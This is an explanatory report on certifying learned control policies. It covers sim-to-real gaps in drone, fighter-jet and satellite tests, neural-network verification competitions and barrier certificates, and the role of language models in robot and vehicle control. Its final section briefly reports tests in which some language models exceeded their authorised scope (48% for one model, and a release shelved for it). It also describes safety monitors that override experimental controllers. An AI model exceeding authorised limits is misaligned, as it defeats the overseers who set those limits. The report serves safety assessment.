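Policies trained only in Swift's original simulator performed poorly on the physical drone, because the real aircraft moved differently from the simulated one and its cameras and motion sensors gave imperfect estimates of its position. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone around the track while an external motion-capture system recorded its true position. They fitted statistical models to both kinds of error, added these models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

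The tokamak team had dealt with most of its uncertainty differently, by varying unknown quantities over a wide range. For the car, engineers could combine the two methods: measure the brake delay on several vehicles, then train with delays from zero to 0.4 seconds. The aggressive law in the last row of the table would then oscillate in most runs and score badly. Both methods still require someone to think of the discrepancy first. If the simulator varies the brakes but keeps the road dry, the policy gets no training on ice.

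Measured corrections can also make a policy dependent on the conditions in which engineers measured them. Kaufmann and colleagues say the errors they corrected depended on the environment, drone, track and sensors. Swift's perception system relied on the track looking as it had in training, so a change of lighting could make it fail. For certification, such conditions would have to become part of the operational design domain, the declared conditions in which the system may be used.

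Swift's policy controlled its actuators less directly than the tokamak policy did. It commanded total thrust and rotation rates, as human drone pilots do, and an inner loop set the individual motor speeds.

### The X-62A flight tests

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force converted for experiments. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, first flew AI agents on it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 the X-62A had made 21 test flights, some of them dogfights against a crewed F-16. Edwards Air Force Base says the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

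The simulator gap appeared here too. Shield AI, one of the developers, recounts in *Autonomy for the World* that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. The test pilots suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company reports an immediate improvement, though it has an obvious interest in reporting one. Across the 21 flights, the whole team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

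Such frequent changes would be very hard to reconcile with civil certification. The test team could make them because the aircraft already had a protective system from the 1990s. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a safety pilot. The 2022 upgrade for machine learning left the core of this system unchanged. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the pilot also brought the aircraft to a suitable height and speed before anyone engaged the experimental software.

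Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the two pilots aboard never had to take over. Officials would not say how often the agents won. The programme manager said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat. The flights support that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent would be safe without the safety trips and the pilots.

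### Flight tests in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent case is InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn it towards a chosen direction. Once a second, the policy commanded three reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by changing speed. On 30 October 2025, the policy became the first AI-based attitude controller to work in orbit. In its first manoeuvre, it brought the satellite to within 1° of the target on every axis in 114 seconds. The satellite's own gyroscopes measured these errors, so they exclude any error in its absolute orientation.

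The real wheels had two faults that the team had deliberately left out of the simulator, to see whether the policy would work anyway. After being switched on, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds, and near zero speed a wheel sometimes stuck and then jumped. In one manoeuvre a stuck wheel delayed settling to 132 seconds, but the policy still reached the target. In a later series, all seven manoeuvres settled within 44 to 96 seconds.

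The operators tightened the safety limits after the team had trained the first version of the policy, so the team changed the reward and trained the policy further. The new reward penalised rotation above 10° per second. It also penalised abrupt changes of command, because the team thought the rotation penalty might otherwise lead the policy to alternate between extreme commands.

The software capped this policy's commands at fixed limits on wheel torque and speed. A separate monitor, the Safety Cage, ran in parallel and would switch the policy off if, for example, the satellite turned faster than 20° per second on any axis. The wheels would then receive no commands until an operator intervened. This backup is simple because InnoCube can tumble harmlessly while its solar panels still collect enough power. An aircraft cannot safely go uncontrolled, so its backup must be able to fly it.

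The 2026 fighter tests could have caused more harm, but their developers have published less about them. In February, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) described agents that Lockheed Martin had trained within hours on billions of simulated missions. The tests also included software to monitor how closely an agent's real behaviour matched the simulation. The software might warn engineers of a difference they had not anticipated, but it would not by itself correct a bad command.

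*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed the lack of real-world sensors as one limit of the X-62A tests. In April 2026, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, an agent on the aircraft used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not the number of attempts or interventions. The X-62A has safety trips, so the protection was presumably much the same as in the dogfights.

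In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had also flown a standard F-16 that the Air Force had fitted with an add-on kit. The kit passes the agent's commands to the existing flight controls without altering the jet's core software, and a pilot in the cockpit serves as the backup and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA's programme manager said that hard questions remained about the trustworthiness of AI in combat.

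Saab has flown its own agents on the Gripen E, a fighter already in operational use, in simulated long-range combat. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, from November 2026, says the agents accumulated millions of simulated flight hours and Saab built safety and control into their development. It mentions no limiter, monitor or backup between the agent and the aircraft's controls. The trials show that the agent can fly the aircraft, but without that information it is largely unclear what would happen if it issued a dangerous command.

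## Can a trained control policy be proved safe?

Flight tests show how a policy behaved in the states that were tested, but the policy could still issue a dangerous command in an untested state. A mathematical proof can cover every state in a specified range. A frozen policy is a fixed formula, though a very long one, so a program called a verifier can analyze it.

Some proofs cover the network alone and show that every input in one set produces an output in another. Others cover the closed loop of network and plant and show that the plant never reaches an unsafe state from any of the stated starting states. Suppose a verifier proves, for the network alone, that the car's policy brakes at 3 m/s² or more whenever the gap is below 10 metres and shrinking. If the car is closing at 10 m/s and starts to brake at 3 m/s² when the gap is 10 metres, it needs 10²/(2 × 3), or about 17 metres, to match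 the speed of the vehicle ahead. It can therefore crash without violating the proven property.

### Searching for a counterexample

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. A very small network might compute

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), x lies between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≥ 0.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each unit separately. The first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because y could equal 0 only if x were 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. A symbolic method keeps x in the formulas. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged on this range, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1, and the property holds.

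If x can lie anywhere between −2 and 1, each ReLU may be active (passing its input on) or inactive (giving zero). To prove that y is never negative, a verifier can look for a counterexample in each combination:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Values of x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | −1 to 0 | x + 1, so 0 to 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | −2 to −1 | 0 |
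| Inactive | Active | None | Impossible |

No combination gives a negative y, so the property holds for the whole range. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Their algorithm is designed to avoid checking most of the combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs one violated rule or limit at a time, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only if the repairs don't produce an answer. In the experiments, the algorithm could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs.

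### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, so checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would have required about 10⁹⁰ cases per network. Each network took in five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scored five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The properties tested included that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and that it never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

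Researchers still use these networks as a standard test. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and many took only about two seconds. They proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter of the total, which shows that the network violates the property in those cases.

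These results all concern single advisories, so they do not prove that two aircraft will stay apart when a pilot or autopilot follows a sequence of them.

### Bounding and branching

The most successful verifier in that competition, α,β-CROWN, encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network. In the small example with x between −2 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 2)/3, and ReLU(x + 1) never falls below α(x + 1) for any slope α from 0 to 1. Therefore

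y ≥ α(x + 1) − (x + 2)/3

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its lowest value is at one end of the range, either −α at x = −2 or 2α − 1 at x = 1. The best choice is α = 1/3, which proves y ≥ −1/3. Optimising such slopes is the "α" part of the method.

Since the bound is below zero, the verifier branches on the sign of x. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs are active and y is 1. If x is at most 0, the second ReLU is inactive, so y = ReLU(x + 1), which cannot be negative. Together the two branches prove the property. The "β" part adds each branch's condition, such as x ≤ 0, to the bound calculation. A graphics processor can work on many branches at once, which is largely why the method scales so much better than early constraint solvers.

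### What verifiers can solve

The VNN-COMP competition has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. In 2026, thirteen tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of these problems.

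| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

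A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. The transformers, which share their architecture with language models, are about two thousand times smaller, but straight-line bounds fit some of their operations less tightly than they fit a ReLU. For 77 of the 200 transformer problems, α,β-CROWN could not determine whether changing each pixel by 1/255 of its range would alter the classification.

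Verifiers can also be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most verifiers report that a property is proved without giving a proof that others can check. The organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer; NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the competition had little chance of detecting a false proof there because the test's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

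Rounding causes subtler trouble. On 50 problems about an adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while two other tools each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counted as both proved and refuted. This probably happened because a counterexample that works only to within 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer in a car rounds every result. An assessor would need a margin larger than the rounding error, and ideally a proof that a separate program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

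### Following the closed loop

To prove something about the car rather than its network, a verifier has to follow the effects of each command. Reachability analysis does this for a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with all permitted initial states, such as gaps from 79 to 100 metres.
2. Calculate bounds on every command that the network could give in those states.
3. Use the equations of the plant to enclose every state that could follow before the next command.
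4. Check whether this enclosure touches the unsafe region.
5. Repeat from the new set of states until the time horizon ends.

If no enclosure touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period. If one does, the result may be inconclusive, because the enclosure also contains states the plant can never reach. The verifier can split the initial set into smaller pieces and try again. A single trajectory that enters the unsafe region is enough to refute the property.

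Enclosures can grow very quickly. Suppose a controller removes half of a position error at every step, and the error starts between −1 and 1 metre. The correction then lies between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. A verifier that does not track how the correction depends on the error subtracts the correction's range from the error's range and gets −1.5 to 1.5 metres. After ten steps, its enclosure extends from about −58 to 58 metres, although the true error is at most a millimetre. Practical tools therefore keep formulas that link commands to states, but the enclosure is still slightly too large at each step, and the excess accumulates.

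The main comparison of such tools is a category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on twelve benchmarks, five of which appear in the table.

| Task | Control steps | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 50 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Drone reaches and holds a height | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
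| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard and robust training | 30 | CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard network and 2.3 for the robust one |
| Cart balances a pole | 500 | CORA proved it only after cutting each initial range to 40% |
| Spacecraft approaches another at a safe speed | 40 | No tool proved it for all the initial states |

The networks have at most a thousand neurons, and the largest has 12 inputs and 6 outputs. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025, although one tool became much faster. The cart's proof covers under 3% of the original set of initial states, because each of four ranges was cut to 40% of its original size.

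In the docking task, simulated spacecraft appeared to behave well, but CORA's enclosure grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends non-linearly on position. In the worst initial state, the spacecraft is also close to that limit, moving at 0.396 metres per second against a limit of 0.403, so even a small overestimate of its speed makes the proof fail. Another tool, JuliaReach, succeeded once the range of initial velocities was halved.

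The obstacle task gave a more hopeful result. CORA finished about 180 times faster on the robust network, which was trained on sets of states, than on a network trained on single states. Engineers who want a proof may therefore do better to train the network to be easier to verify from the start than to look for a stronger verifier afterwards.

The tokamak controller described earlier would still be far beyond the reach of such a proof. It issues 10,000 commands per second, so one second of operation would involve twenty times as many steps as the cart example.

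### Learned certificates

A certificate is a function of the state. If it has certain properties everywhere in a region, the system is safe or stable for as long as the assumptions hold, so a proof need not follow the control loop step by step. The energy-like Lyapunov function used earlier for the car certifies stability. A barrier certificate certifies safety by marking out a set of states that contains no crash and that the system can never leave.

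For a car closing at speed v on a vehicle ahead that holds a steady speed, with a gap of d and brakes that can deliver 6 m/s², a suitable function is

B = d − v²/12

As long as B is at least zero, there is enough room to brake. If the policy brakes at a m/s², then

dB/dt = −v + va/6 = −v(1 − a/6)

When B reaches zero, braking at 6 m/s² keeps B at zero until the car has matched the other vehicle's speed. The verifier then only has to prove that the policy brakes at 6 m/s² in every state where B = 0 and the car is closing on the other vehicle. This reduces a claim about the whole journey to one about the network alone, which is the kind that verifiers handle best.

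For more complicated plants, engineers may not know a suitable function, so they train a second network to serve as one. Training on sampled states cannot guarantee that the conditions hold between the samples, so the verifier searches for a state that violates them. If it found, for example, that the policy brakes at only 5.4 m/s² when the gap is 12 metres and the closing speed is 12 m/s, engineers could add that state to the training data and train again. They repeat this until the verifier proves that no counterexample exists or until they give up, because the process is not guaranteed to succeed.

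VNN-COMP 2026 included twelve problems with safety certificates of this kind, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all twelve, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six, so a trained certificate needs checking. The stability problems for the simulated drone were harder for most tools, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them. PyRAT, which had solved every ACAS Xu problem, found eight counterexamples but no proofs.

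Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It finished second overall with no recorded errors, but a competition can detect a wrong result only when it conflicts with another tool's result or a known answer.

### What a proof assumes

A closed-loop proof applies to a model of the plant. In the drone benchmark, that model is a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion, because verifiers handle ReLUs more easily than sines and cosines. Unless someone bounds the network's error, the proof does not cover the equations. Even with that bound, it would not cover a real drone that departs from the equations, for example because of a bent propeller. Likewise, a proof based on InnoCube's simulator would not have covered the satellite's sticking wheels.

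Engineers can include disturbances in a proof if they can bound them. One ARCH-COMP benchmark, a simple steered vehicle, adds an unknown error of at most 0.0001 to the acceleration command. A larger bound would make the proof more useful but harder, because the enclosure would widen at every step. Engineers have to judge which bound to use, based on evidence from the real plant.

A safety proof also depends on how often the controller is assumed to update its command. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range within half a second if it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the updates as continuous and found that the same controller misses the deadline. Both results are probably right, since they describe different systems.

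The proof for the car keeping its distance covers only a narrow scenario. The car ahead starts at least 79 metres away, moving slightly faster than the controlled car, and is then commanded to brake at 2 m/s². The analysis ends after five seconds, when the car ahead is still moving at about 23 m/s. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the stop, an emergency stop at 6 m/s², or another vehicle cutting in. A certificate could remove the time limit, but engineers would still have to specify how hard other drivers may brake.

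The specification can be wrong in less obvious ways, such as in how it assumes a pilot will respond. VerticalCAS, another ARCH-COMP benchmark, uses nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, is descending at one of four rates, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the networks pass at the two slowest rates. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, they pass only at the slowest.

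At the fastest rate, 28.5 feet per second, no network could pass the test. Even if the pilot pulls up immediately at a third of g, the strongest acceleration the benchmark permits, the aircraft is within 98 feet of the intruder after two seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about bad requirements seems to apply here too, because a proof can only be as good as the property being proved.

### Why cameras make the specification hard

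Each of the five inputs to ACAS Xu has a physical meaning, so an engineer can express "the intruder is far away" as an inequality. A small colour image of 200 by 100 pixels has 60,000 inputs, and no single input represents a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write inequalities that include every image of a pedestrian in the road and exclude every image of an empty road, so even a perfect verifier would have no formal property to check.

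The most common substitute is robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range. This requirement is easy to write down and covers some sensor noise. But it applies only near particular test images, and a shadow or a wet lens can change many pixels by far more than that amount.

Some researchers vary the camera's position instead of the pixels. In MetaRoom, another set of VNN-COMP problems, they calculate how an indoor scene would look as the camera moves or turns. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are tiny. One, for example, is a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a camera would shake on a robot driving over a carpet.

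A more ambitious approach puts an image generator in front of the controller. The generator is a neural network trained to produce the image a camera would capture from a given position. For the taxiing aircraft in the results above, the combined network takes the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Because there are only four inputs, engineers can write a specification again. Nine tools solved all 60 problems.

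However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes scenes with a puddle or a parked lorry if the generator never learned to draw them. A related set of 21 problems gives some reason for doubt. In these problems, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best verifiers found 12 cases in which the estimate fell outside the permitted range, so either the picture or the estimate was wrong.

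Engineers can also analyse perception separately from control. If the camera system never overestimates the gap by more than 1 metre, the policy can subtract 1 metre from every estimate, and the barrier proof then applies to the true gap. Engineers must still justify the 1-metre limit, and tests can only support it statistically. If the error were within the limit in 99.9% of images, it would still exceed the limit an average of 72 times an hour at 20 images per second.

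NNV and n2v, two tools in VNN-COMP, offer a statistical method called conformal prediction, which uses a sample of test results to calculate a bound that holds with a stated probability. It can handle larger networks and images than exact proof can. The probability is valid only if the images encountered in service resemble the test sample, so a car tested in summer would need new evidence before driving in snow.

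## What do language models decide in a control loop?

A language model takes in text and often images, so engineers can rarely specify the input range and the property that a verifier would need. How much this matters depends on the model's job, which can range from work completed before the machine starts to choosing every movement of a robot arm.

### Writing code and rewards before deployment

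A language model used only to design a controller has no authority at run time. Eureka, a system that Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, used GPT-4 to write rewards for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a task description, then proposed several reward programs. Eureka trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 used the results to write better rewards. Across 29 simulated environments, the final rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks.

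An assessor can treat the resulting controller like any other frozen policy, because no language model runs inside it. Someone still has to read the reward carefully, because a collision penalty that is too small does the same harm whether a person or a language model set it.

Other design tools use a conventional method for the mathematics. Eslami and Yu cite one that combines language-model agents with an established algorithm to turn a plain-language request into a certified controller. The certificate covers the specification as written, even if that specification misstates the request.

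### Advising an operator

Staff at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California use a language-model tool to find and summarise technical documents. This is a modest form of field use, since people read the tool's answers and decide what to do with them.

An adviser has no formal authority over the plant, but it can still influence what happens there if the operator lacks the time or information to disagree. An operator with ten seconds to act and no second source of information may simply follow the advice, and the hazard analysis should then treat that advice almost as a command.

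### Setting targets, gains and limits

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, argue that a language model is most useful in a control system as a slow supervisor above a fast, certified inner loop. In simplified form, they write the control law as

u(t) = κ(x(t); θₖ), for t between tₖ and tₖ₊₁

where tₖ is the time of the k-th call to the model and θₖ is the set of values it returned. These may be targets, limits, gains or the number of an operating mode. The inner loop κ recalculates the command every few milliseconds, while θ changes every few seconds or minutes. If a call fails, the inner loop keeps the old values. Old values can be dangerous too. With ten seconds between calls, a car at 20 m/s covers 200 metres, which may take it from a dry road onto ice.

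Purdue University's Talk2Drive used GPT-4 in a real car in 2023 to turn spoken requests, such as a wish to hurry, into driving parameters such as the target speed. Conventional controllers steered and braked, and a human driver sat ready to take over. The evidence comes from test tracks, not public traffic.

Targets, gains and limits differ in how much harm a bad value can do. In the earlier example, a language model that changes the following gap does not change the law u = e + 2ė, so the delay margin stays at 0.65 seconds. The chosen gap may be too short, but the loop will not start to oscillate. A model that changes the gains could select u = 10e + 14.8ė and cut the margin to 0.10 seconds. Limits need the most care, because a model that can raise the speed limit can remove the car's protection against bad targets, including those the model sets. Engineers can avoid this by letting the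 model adjust comfort limits but not safety limits.

### Choosing among tested skills

In 2022 Google's SayCan gave a language model a list of skills that a mobile robot had already learned, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. The language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the request, and a separate learned function estimated how likely the skill was to work from the robot's current position. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two estimates.

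Suppose someone reports a spilled drink. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but 0.2 for feasibility because no sponge is in view, for a product of 0.12. "Go to the counter" might score 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot goes to the counter first. Of 101 requests tested in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a valid plan for 84% and completed 74%.

When a language model chooses from a fixed list of skills, an assessor can test each skill and many of the possible sequences. Later systems are not limited to such a list. Hi Robot (2025) writes its subgoals in free text and passes them to a learned policy that moves the robot. It has worked on physical robots in the laboratory, but an assessor cannot list every subgoal it might write.

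### Issuing motions directly

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction straight into robot motions. Developers take a model that already connects images with text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The first, Google's RT-2 of 2023, wrote its motions as text tokens, the same units in which a language model writes words. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the general form as a probability distribution

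π(Aₜ | oₜ), with Aₜ = (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁)

where the observation oₜ contains the images, the instruction and the robot's own joint positions, and Aₜ is a "chunk" of the next H actions. Chunks let a model that runs a few times a second drive a robot that needs tens of commands a second. They also delay its reactions. If a chunk holds 50 actions and the robot executes 50 a second, the robot may act for a whole second on old pictures unless the software replaces the chunk early.

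The newest models were trained on far more data than RT-2. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people. Physical Intelligence's 2025 model, π0.5, cleaned homes that were not in its training data. For its successor, π*0.6, the company added reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts and from expert corrections. On the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, this more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

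These results come from physical robots in laboratories and homes. They measure how often the robot completes its task but give little information about how it fails. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A certification authority would probably find that more troubling than a lower score, because a declared operating domain cannot easily list every arrangement of objects on a table.

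### A general-purpose model as the robot's policy

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, used no robot training. They connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, to a simulated two-armed robot. At each turn the model received three camera views, the state of the arms and a written record of the attempt so far. It then chose a target position for one or both grippers, or gave up. Conventional software planned a path to the target and executed it at 25 commands a second.

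Astra completed 22.48% of 2,100 trials, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The table compares it with DM0.5, the best of those policies.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra, success | DM0.5, success |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
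| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

The comparison slightly favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models, but not the public policies, a written account of each task and its scoring stages. Astra's failures were often physical. In a tower-building task, it succeeded in 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best trained policy, and in one episode the arm knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. The team used real hardware only for diagnosis, and some unsafe actions damaged it.

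GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.88% through the same interface. An assessor who tested the system with one language model would therefore know very little about the same system with another.

Astra formally sets targets for a conventional controller, much as Talk2Drive does, but in effect it decides the robot's motion. The car's inner loop in Talk2Drive has a well-defined task of its own, while the robot's software only works out how to reach each point the model specifies. That software can reject a target as invalid, but Zhang and colleagues state that it does not guarantee a collision-free path.

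### Reorganising tools, workflow and goals

A language model can also decide which programs run and how they fit together. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated robotics competition that used a trained vision-language-action model for most tasks. The team gave 14 tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, because Astra could solve some that the trained model could not. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop and observes the results. Agents that control robots may choose among learned skills, write new control code or direct a low-level policy. The paper calls this approach practical in simulation because current models can use tools for hours.

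Code that an agent writes while the robot is operating creates a certification problem that a menu of skills does not, because such code lacks the parent requirement and the tests that DO-178C demands.

There is less evidence about systems that revise their own goals. Eslami and Yu include such systems in their theory, but their experiments don't test goal revision. The experiments are small numerical simulations of adaptation, switching and reconfiguration that use simple rules in place of a language model.

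### The five-level hierarchy

Eslami and Yu describe run-time authority with four variables,

q(t) = {θ(t), α(t), c(t), ζ(t)}

which stand for the parameters, the choice of controller, the workflow or architecture, and the goal. The five levels of agency add them in steps. The examples in the last column apply the definitions to systems described so far.

| Level | What the system may change while it runs | In the car | Example |
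|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed policy | Nothing, although it may follow a predefined switching rule | Always uses u = e + 2ė | MCAS; the frozen tokamak policy |
| 2. Adaptation and memory | Parameters θ and internal memory | Raises the gains if the brakes seem weak | The X-15's MH-96; NASA's F-15 network |
| 3. Strategy and tool selection | The choice α among predefined controllers or tools | Picks normal following or an emergency stop | SayCan |
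| 4. Workflow | The architecture c | Inserts an object tracker before the brake controller | An agent that rearranges its tools and policies |
| 5. Goals and generative design | The goal ζ, together with α and c, within a permitted set | Decides that a smooth ride matters more than arriving on time | Theory only in Eslami and Yu's paper |

Each level includes the powers of the levels below it and needs additional conditions for stability. Autonomy is separate from level, because a Level 1 system can also run without help.

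By the definitions above, a fixed vision-language-action model belongs at Level 1, along with the simplest cruise control. Its weights are frozen, one network handles every task through the same pipeline, and a person supplies the instruction. Kadam and Parsa report that most such models also keep no memory of earlier observations. Eslami and Yu do not discuss vision-language-action models, so this ranking is an inference, but it follows quite directly.

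An assessor needs to know both how much of the controller can change and how directly its output reaches the actuators. A Level 1 model may command every joint of a robot strong enough to break someone's arm. MCAS was also at Level 1, and it had enough authority to crash two aircraft. A Level 5 planner that may rewrite its goals can do little immediate damage if it only proposes a weekly cleaning rota for a manager to approve.

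The ranking is less clear for newer designs. The π0.5 model generates a subtask in text before it acts, and π0.7 produces images of intermediate goals. Eslami and Yu allow the variable ζ to stand for task specifications and reference trajectories that a system generates online. Read literally, this means that a robot that selects the subtask "pick up the plate" while cleaning a kitchen is revising its goal, which would move it from Level 1 to Level 5. A more sensible reading would reserve Level 5 for changes to the overall task, but someone has to decide what counts as such a change for each system.

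Including memory in Level 2 causes a similar problem, because memory is not one of the four decision variables in Eslami and Yu's definition of agency. Many conventional controllers keep a running total of past errors to remove a steady offset, and hardly anyone would call that agency. Each level of the ladder also includes the ones below it, but real systems may skip levels. SayCan, for example, selects skills without adjusting any parameters. For a safety case, a list of which variables the system may change, and over what range, would be more useful than the level number.

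Other scales use the same words differently. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (2025), which Yu also co-wrote, proposes vehicle levels from 0 to 4. A car reaches Level 2 on that scale by interpreting a passenger's goals in conversation and adjusting its plans. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), autonomy describes how control and review are divided between person and machine, and agency describes how far the machine's actions reach. A manufacturer's claim of "Level 2" is therefore ambiguous unless the manufacturer names the scale.

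### Authority by instruction and authority by design

Engineers can limit a language model by instruction, telling it what it may do, or by design, building the system so that it cannot do anything else. For example, they can write "never set a gap below 30 metres" in the prompt, or they can have the software between the model and the inner loop reject any smaller number. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for what the design permits: the tools an agent has, the permissions it holds and the systems it can reach.

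An instruction is only as reliable as the model's obedience to it, which changes between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which a model faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond the target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

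These tests used software tasks, and a score of zero applies only to the situations tested. Still, the results suggest that a safety case that relies on a model's obedience would need new evidence for each new model. A limit in separate, conventional software stays the same when the model changes, and engineers can verify it once by ordinary methods. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) similarly argue in *The CASE Framework* that, for company software, certifying an agent no longer certifies its behaviour, because it depends on inputs that no test suite lists.

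The robot experiments used both kinds of limit. Zhang and colleagues' prompt described the model's role and the rules of interaction, and the interface offered only two tools, one to move the grippers and one to give up. If the model output an invalid target, the software returned an error and the arm did not move. This stopped requests outside the permitted format and range, but design limits exclude only what engineers thought to encode, so a valid target could still send the arm through a tower of blocks.

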